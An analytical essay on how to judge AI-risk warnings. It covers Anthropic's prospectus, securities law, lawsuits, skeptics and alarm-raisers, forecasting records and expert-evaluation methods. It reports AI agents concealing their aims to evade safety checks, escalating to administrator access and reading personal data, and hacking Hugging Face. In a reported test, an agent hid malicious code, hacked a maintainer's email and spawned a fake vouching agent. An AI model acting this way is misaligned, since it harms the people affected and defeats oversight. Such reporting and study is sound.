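Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company soon told former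 employees that it would not do so, and released most of them from the agreement. Kokotajlo therefore lost nothing, but his refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose most of what he owned.

Such agreements can make a company's former staff look much less worried than they are. Suppose 20 people leave a developer and ten of them think it is reckless. If eight of those ten sign to protect their equity, the public hears two warnings and may conclude that only a tenth of those who left were worried, when half were.

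In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to give up these agreements and let staff raise risks in public. The next month Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticize the company, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers. It does not protect someone who, like Coxon, goes straight to social media.

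### Sincerity and accuracy

Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to the AI industry, believes that Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote but thinks they are wrong. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, free from guardrails and let run for days without supervision. Newport expects such agents to do serious harm, but doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He suspects that many people at the companies hold something like a religious belief that AI will either heal the world or destroy it.

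If Newport is right about this belief, even a resignation at great personal sacrifice is weak evidence of the danger, because someone who holds the belief might resign no matter how the models behaved. A resignation by someone who joined a company willingly and left in alarm is stronger evidence, because that person may have seen something new.

Coxon joined Anthropic around May 2026, when its leaders' fears were already well known, and left about four months later. He told Mills that models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor, and that the summer's break-ins had made the danger evident. This suggests that events inside the companies worried him more than he had expected. But much of what he cited was public by September, so he may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else.

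### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and its risk factors, the dangers that could hurt the business. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, and more than 90 of its roughly 300 pages are about risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Facebook's (now Meta's) 2012 share sale. But the length of the list is a poor measure of the danger, because the risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause a global catastrophe.

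In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), journalists had wondered how lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization. Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop or use it without appropriate safeguards. This wording commits Anthropic only to the fact that some people are concerned, without giving a probability or revealing whether the company shares the concern.

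The same people had been much blunter elsewhere. Seven weeks earlier Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company.

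The less dramatic disclosures are more useful. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is a reason for caution when the company reports that a new model is well behaved, since a model that can hide its aims may pass a test it should fail. Anthropic also warned that its models increasingly carry out its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore weaken the research meant to detect it, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors.

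The company also gave investors details of its models' break-ins during tests. One model had used a password it found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Those tasks were to break into computers, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. In August the company had described the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as an alignment failure.

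Some of the most serious risks in the document are ordinary financial ones. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Customers can cut their use of Anthropic's models fairly quickly, and defaulting on certain obligations could put the company in default on others.

These commitments make it expensive to fall behind. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and, in his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That is hard to reconcile with Newport's claim that Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon their most dangerous agents with almost no effect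 on expected revenue.

A prospectus is also written for investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. If an agent shut down a hospital, for example, investors could lose money through lawsuits and lost customers. Injuries to patients would affect investors financially only to the extent that the company had to pay for them.

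### Why disclosure protects the company too

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued before the filing that Anthropic had long risked little by talking about existential risk, and that the subject had helped it stand out from other developers. A prospectus is more serious because the company's officers and directors sign it, large banks put their names to it, and investors can sue over what it contains. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from leaving dangers out much more than it discourages them from including too many.

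Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's filing for a share sale misstates a material fact or misleads them by leaving one out. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares, but these defendants are not liable if they show that they took reasonable care to check the facts.

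Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a buyer sued when the price had fallen to $50, and a court found that the company had concealed a material danger, the buyer could recover up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $20 billion. Anthropic could not safely leave out the risk of a catastrophe just because it was unlikely, and the omission would have been especially hard to defend because its chief executive talks about catastrophe in public.

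Disclosing a danger in its prospectus gives a company a legal defense. If an accident ruins Anthropic, shareholders who sue will have to identify something it hid, and its lawyers will be able to point to 90 pages of warnings. Courts also tend to reject lawsuits over optimistic forecasts if the company gave specific warnings alongside them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of. This makes a prospectus warning closer to one a company gives almost automatically than to one that seriously harms it.

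A warning of extinction may do particularly little to put investors off a company. Suppose shares in Anthropic and in a supermarket chain will each be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of both to $90, so it gives investors no reason to prefer the supermarket. A 10 per cent chance of an accident that bankrupts only Anthropic would reduce its shares to $90 and leave the supermarket's at $100. Investors who think this way should worry more about a lawsuit that could bankrupt Anthropic than about extinction.

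Legal liability does not explain why other AI companies have not issued the extinction warning that appears in Anthropic's prospectus. Mills reports that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to include such an extreme warning in this kind of filing. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's leaders had been warning about extinction for years, so its lawyers could hardly leave it out. If so, the prospectus largely repeats those earlier warnings and is not new evidence for a reader who already knows them.

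Companies have less freedom when they describe things that have already happened. Facebook warned in its 2012 filing that the shift to mobile phones might reduce its revenue, and investors sued, alleging that the shift was already doing so. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and Facebook settled it for $35 million in 2018 while denying wrongdoing. Shareholders later sued over a Facebook report that presented the misuse of users' data as a possibility, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained users' data. An appeals court let that case go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding the legal question.

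After such cases, a careful lawyer does not write that something "could" happen when it already has. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" are the informative part, because the company could get into trouble for inventing or hiding past circumventions.

The law treats opinions more leniently. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not really hold the opinion, or if it misled investors about the basis for the opinion by leaving out facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, does not vouch for what companies write. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

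### How opponents use the warnings

Public warnings give opponents something to quote. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI. An employer with shares to sell might object to warnings being used this way, even if Hubinger did not.

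On November 12 a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, took the same approach in court, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Amodei had called for a slowdown partly to avoid such a disaster, and the plaintiffs were now using warnings like his to argue that his company should stop developing those models altogether.

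The federal rule that lets one side use the other's own statements against it would almost certainly cover essays that Amodei published as chief executive. It also covers what employees say about matters within their jobs while they still work for the company. Hubinger's post about alignment therefore probably qualifies, but Coxon's probably doesn't because he had already resigned, although he could testify in person. Hubinger, who stayed, may therefore have created more legal trouble for Anthropic than Coxon did. California state courts apply a narrower rule, under which the company must generally have authorized the person to speak for it on the subject.

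The nonprofits will need more than the executives' warnings to win in court. Someone already injured could use the warnings to show that executives knew of the danger, but the nonprofits want to prevent an injury that has not happened. An executive's fear that some future AI might kill everyone does not establish that the next model is likely to. California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The companies can reply that their leaders asked for regulation and that courts should not punish them for asking.

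Staying silent would also carry a legal risk. Tobacco companies faced enormous claims partly because their internal documents showed what they had hidden. A developer that has publicly warned about AI would be hard to accuse of hiding the danger. Its warnings would protect it less against claims from bystanders, such as a hospital that someone else's agent attacks, because bystanders, unlike customers, can't avoid the risk by deciding not to use the agent.

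### Whether companies will stop warning

Anthropic has continued to speak publicly so far, although it filed confidentially for its share sale in June and companies preparing such sales have to be careful about what they say. Amodei published his essay in September, and Hubinger and Marks answered Coxon. Unhappy investors would find it hard to change this, because a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. An executive whom shareholders could easily replace might be more cautious.

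Companies may make their warnings vaguer before they stop giving them. A developer that sells shares has to disclose material risks, but it can do so in language that commits it to very little. Executives who expect lawyers to quote them could start writing their essays like prospectuses. The public would still hear that concerns exist, but not who holds them, how likely those people think a disaster is, or what they have seen that worries them.

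After a machine injures someone, American law generally bars the victim from using the company's later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. No equivalent rule covers warnings a developer gave before anyone was hurt. Legislators could write one, but developers might then warn about everything to protect themselves, as companies already do in the risk factors they disclose to investors.

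Lawsuits could make companies less candid, more so in their internal documents than in what they publish. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so a cautious lawyer might advise researchers not to put their fears in writing, or not to investigate them at all, much as Meta's lawyers allegedly did with data on children. Laws that require incident reports reduce this temptation, but a developer can report only the incidents its staff have looked for.

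## Skeptics and alarm-raisers outside the companies

If the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies more guarded, the public will rely more on outsiders. These skeptics and alarm-raisers don't sell agents, but many have book sales, audiences or grants that depend on their view of AI. They disagree about the risk at least as sharply as Amodei and Huang do.

### The skeptics' case

One influential group of skeptics accepts much of what AI companies say about their technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue society will change only as fast as people and organizations do. For example, even if AI invented drugs much faster, the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients.

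By the same reasoning, a very capable agent is not necessarily powerful, because the damage it can do also depends on which machines it can reach and how well other people's systems withstand it. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They think that AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and critics who focus on slowing AI down both ignore the obstacles that limit a capable model's effects.

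Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt the usual evidence for it. Most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and agents are much better at these than at open-ended work. When the team had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a more realistic test than a coding score, because researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Developers will soon replace the models tested, so the team plans to repeat the test regularly.

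Their argument about slow institutions is strongest when an AI needs someone's permission. A hospital has to decide to buy a system, and a regulator has to approve a drug. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval, so slow institutions may delay AI's benefits more than its attacks.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "AI". In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she traces it to a 1950s grant proposal that used it as a single label for a mixture of projects. People now use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and generate text. Bender considers this broad use part of a marketing pitch because it suggests that a single technology can do all these things.

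Bender co-wrote the paper at the center of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of AI paradise and AI apocalypse as two forms of the same hype. The best argument for putting present harms first is that they already have identifiable victims, such as people denied benefits by a faulty automated system. Legislators can help these people without first settling how a superintelligence would behave.

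But the history of a word does not show what today's programs can do. Kagan-Kans (2026) complains in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the political left mocks and ignores AI when it should engage with it. Critics of present harms don't need to belittle the technology, since a more capable system can often do more harm.

### The alarm-raisers' case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

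1. Developers do not write a model's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can read the resulting aims from the numbers.
2. Aims that produce good behavior in training can produce something else in new conditions. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with strange aims would not need to hate people. It would want the resources they use, and would want to stop them from switching it off or building a rival.
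4. It would win, and people would get no second try. Tests on weaker systems cannot show what a system will do once it is strong enough to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. The break-ins of 2026 support the early steps of their argument, since agents trained to score well attacked real organizations to do so. The break-ins are much weaker evidence for the last two steps, because people stopped these agents and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

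In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, worked for Google until 2023. He said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compared it to a five-year-old supervising an adult (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

Christiano helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued that this training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to exploit the difference. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent,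 which posed as a user and vouched for the code.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the chance of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions.

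Christiano is not really an outsider. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, notes that he once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to twelve months or more. Such a pause would be costly for OpenAI, so his board seat does not easily explain the proposal.

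### What outsiders have at stake

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller, and its authors would find it hard to say they had changed their minds. Skeptics can also build a career on one idea. After their essay on AI as a "normal" technology attracted wide attention, Narayanan and Kapoor used *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to rename their newsletter after it and announce a book for 2027. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their 2026 argument to launch STABL, a nonprofit that will study the obstacles they say others neglect.

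These rewards give all these writers a reason to defend views they have already published, even if later evidence weighs against those views. But the rewards don't explain where the views came from. Yudkowsky, for example, was warning about superintelligence two decades before the book.

Some alarm-raisers receive money from people who own shares in AI companies. In January 2026 the Good Ventures foundation gave $700,000 to support Hinton's safety work, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, has donated to MIRI.

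Donors who hold Anthropic shares might make a nonprofit reluctant to criticize the company. Their donations do not explain why MIRI wants to ban what Anthropic is building, since a ban would lower the value of those shares. Hinton's public warnings also began almost three years before the gift.

Other critics gain directly if AI companies lose. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, dismisses most media scenarios of catastrophe as science fiction that does not help policymaking. He discloses that he represents plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits over AI. Yann LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover and doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company working on a different kind of AI, so he is also an insider, but one who benefits if investors lose faith in language models.

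### What outsiders lack

Professors and nonprofit researchers have no customers to lose if they say that a new agent is dull, dangerous or impossible to judge. This freedom is the main reason to listen to them. But they still need attention, and they usually get more of it by making a confident forecast than by admitting they don't know.

Most outsiders also lack access to unreleased models, which led some skeptics to underrate Claude Mythos Preview.

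Outsiders seldom face consequences for being wrong. An alarm-raiser whose deadline passes can set a later one, and if a skeptic is wrong about extinction, no one will be left to hold them responsible. Bets can impose a small penalty. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if humanity were extinct. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking for someone who puts the chance of such an extinction by then above 50 per cent.

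Caplan was less successful with a bet about what AI could do. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would reliably earn As on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the same midterm about two months later.

### Predictions that can now be checked

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that nanotechnology capable of wiping out humanity would arrive no later than 2010. He has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age, but the guess shows how long he has expected disaster from new technology.

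Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. In early 2022 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 per cent. In a forecasting tournament later that year, AI experts expected a gold medal in 2030, and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, expected one in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

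Yudkowsky's forecast was closest, but even he thought the result unlikely. His probability for it was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. It is stronger evidence against the superforecasters, who were also far more skeptical about extinction. They had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark advances that did happen, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

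Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he still worked for Google and was not yet warning the public about AI. He predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He now admits he was off by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which would still mean that AI largely replaces them by about 2031. Models did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept employing radiologists, which is broadly consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' argument.

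One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own forecasts has come close to failing. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be.

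In spring 2025 a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by summer 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. AI improved much faster than Kapoor and Narayanan's essay led readers to expect, although Wilson's results do not refute their claim, which only ruled out a meaningful AI lead.

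People who comment on how AI compares with human forecasters have stakes of their own. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a summary of a survey about when AI would overtake superforecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close and discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company. Readers can check both of his assessments against the published scores.

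These examples suggest that skeptics tend to underestimate what models will be able to do, while alarm-raisers and enthusiasts tend to overestimate how quickly new technology will change the world. There are too few examples to rank anybody. They are also weak evidence about whose predictions of catastrophe to trust, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI.

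### Experts in companies and universities

If financial stakes explained most of the disagreement, experts who work for companies should hold very different views from those who don't. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a clear difference on one question. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

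The gap is large, but the question is about trust in companies, and experts know their own employers best. Company staff might have seen careful work that academics have not, or they might be judging themselves too favorably.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies predictions, has since asked more specific questions about AI progress in repeated surveys of one expert panel, LEAP. In August and September 2025, 277 experts took part: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* reported no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts. Industry leaders, however, were far more optimistic than the experts or the public.

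This fits poorly with the idea that anyone paid by an AI company sees the future differently. Leaders have larger stakes than ordinary employees, but they may also have become leaders because they were unusually optimistic. The comparison can detect only large differences, since a percentage based on 57 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. FRI also corrected its report of one question, after first describing people's predictions of how the panel would later answer as if they were ordinary probabilities.

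Surveys of this kind cannot show that a job changed anyone's mind, because people choose employers partly by their views. The 21-point gap in Pew's survey could have existed before any of these experts took their current jobs. Self-selection could also hide an effect of the job. If companies attracted unusually worried people and then made them complacent, their staff might end up with the same views as everyone else.

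### A debate between worried and skeptical forecasters

FRI also tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 and asked each side to work out what would change the other's mind.

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and distributed much of Good Ventures' money, recommended many of them.

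The debate lasted eight weeks. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.

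The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and some related questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
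| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimates started 250 times as high as the skeptics' and finished about 170 times as high. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to governments and the public starting to take notice of AI. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

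Rosenberg and colleagues found no sign that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Despite their different headline numbers, both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance that it would eventually do great harm. The skeptics expected such harm to take much longer and doubted that it would kill everyone.

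### Background assumptions

Participants looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their estimates) that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

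A concerned participant, under the alias Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent. Riley would have raised it to 35 if METR found these abilities, or lowered it to about 24 if it did not. Flint, a skeptic, would have gone from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent after a positive finding and stayed at 1.1 otherwise. A positive finding would therefore have raised both estimates but widened the gap between them.

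Some evidence would move the two sides in opposite directions. Participants considered how their estimates would change if a leading model proved able to deceive human experts over a long period. The typical skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent, while the typical concerned participant's would fall from 21 to 18 per cent. Concerned participants sometimes lowered their estimates because they thought a visible warning would make people act.

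Events may already have settled one crux. Participants asked whether a developer would disable a model that had cost at least $10 million after it hacked something or otherwise sought power without permission. OpenAI deactivated the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. That would probably count if the model cost that much. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people what they think now.

Most of the disagreement came from assumptions about how the world works. Skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and complicated predictions usually fail. Concerned participants started from the fact that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction, and they trusted theoretical arguments more. Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that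 people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

The choice of starting point can account for nearly the whole gap. Suppose a skeptic thinks five separate things must go wrong for humanity to die out, each with a probability of 25 per cent. Multiplying those probabilities gives a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Suppose a concerned person thinks three separate things must go right for humanity to survive, each with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance of survival is then about 73 per cent, and the risk 27 per cent. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' initial estimates.

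Commercial interest does not explain this gap well, since superforecasters and nonprofit researchers do not sell AI agents, but other stakes may matter. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned group had a stronger motive to believe it was right, because AI safety researchers would then be among the most important people in history. He thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent. Concerned researchers also depended more on grants for work on AI risk, but they may have chosen that work because they were already worried.

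Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative crux for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, which the typical skeptic considered completely uninformative.

The study has serious limits. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the results do not show how common either view is. Nobody knows whether anyone can forecast technology decades ahead. Some answers were also unstable. For example, participants considered how they would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants tended to say they would be much more worried, but after about an hour, the typical one said they would be less worried.

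Readers also can't always tell from a single probability how little its author knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at one in six, while someone who counts every possible star puts it at four in six, though both know the same facts. Two people who give different values for p(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, may likewise differ mainly in how they treat what they don't know.

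People can also agree on policy without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. One skeptic in the debate thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. In November 2025, Kapoor and other skeptics published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with forecasters who expect much faster change (Kapoor et al., 2025). Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, supported independent audits, and opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own. The probability matters more for the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a ban would also prevent most of the benefits that the skeptics expect.

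## How to weigh a statement about risk

Legislators and voters have to choose between such policies, but few of them can judge for themselves whether Yudkowsky or Kapoor is right, so they have to decide whom to believe and how much. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who contradict each other.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at:

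1. The arguments each expert gives, including how well each one answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and professional qualifications.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise, though a skilled debater can look well informed without being so.

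Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert more than one with a clear bias. This advice rarely applies to the dispute over AI agents, because both sides usually have a stake and there is nearly always other evidence to consider. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, for example when researchers habitually overstate their findings to attract funding. AI developers and AI safety researchers could both have this problem.

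Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can work out today whether that is right, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if a novice never learns what it is. Nobody could check a prediction of human extinction afterwards, so listeners have to look at the speaker's smaller predictions.

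Other philosophers have objected that applying these tests well takes expertise, for instance to know which qualifications mean anything. The objection is weaker for questions such as who pays a speaker or whether a prediction with a specific date came true.

### When ten speakers count as one

Goldman uses a short calculation to show when a second opinion adds nothing. When two people assert the same claim, their combined likelihood ratio is the first person's ratio multiplied by

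probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false.

A blind follower always agrees with the leader, so the probability of agreement is 1 whether the claim is true or false, and the combined likelihood ratio is no higher than the leader's. The same is true of a follower who would agree 80 per cent of the time in either case. A second person's agreement adds support for a claim only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

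In the earlier example, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a listener's estimate of a danger from 20 to 43 per cent. The effect of nine more warnings depends on how the other speakers reached their views.

| The nine other speakers | Chance of danger after all ten warnings |
| --- | --- |
| Simply repeat the first | 43% |
| Each agree with the first 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% if it is not | 68% |
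| Each reach their view independently, with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Over 99.9% |

One more independent speaker would have raised the estimate from 43 to 69 per cent, slightly more than the nine near-followers in the middle row did together.

People who have never spoken to each other can also count as a single source if they share a stake. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a stake is strong enough to make everyone in a group issue the same warning, whether or not the danger is real. The group would then issue a unanimous warning at least a third of the time even if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 3, however large the group is. The same limit applies to reassurance from investors who all own chip shares.

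A second speaker who relies on the first one's evidence can still add something, as long as they would have noticed a mistake. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack but rejected the company's explanation of the agents' motive, so they were not just repeating the company's account. Musk's post that "Dario is right" gave no sign that he had checked anything.

### Six questions to ask

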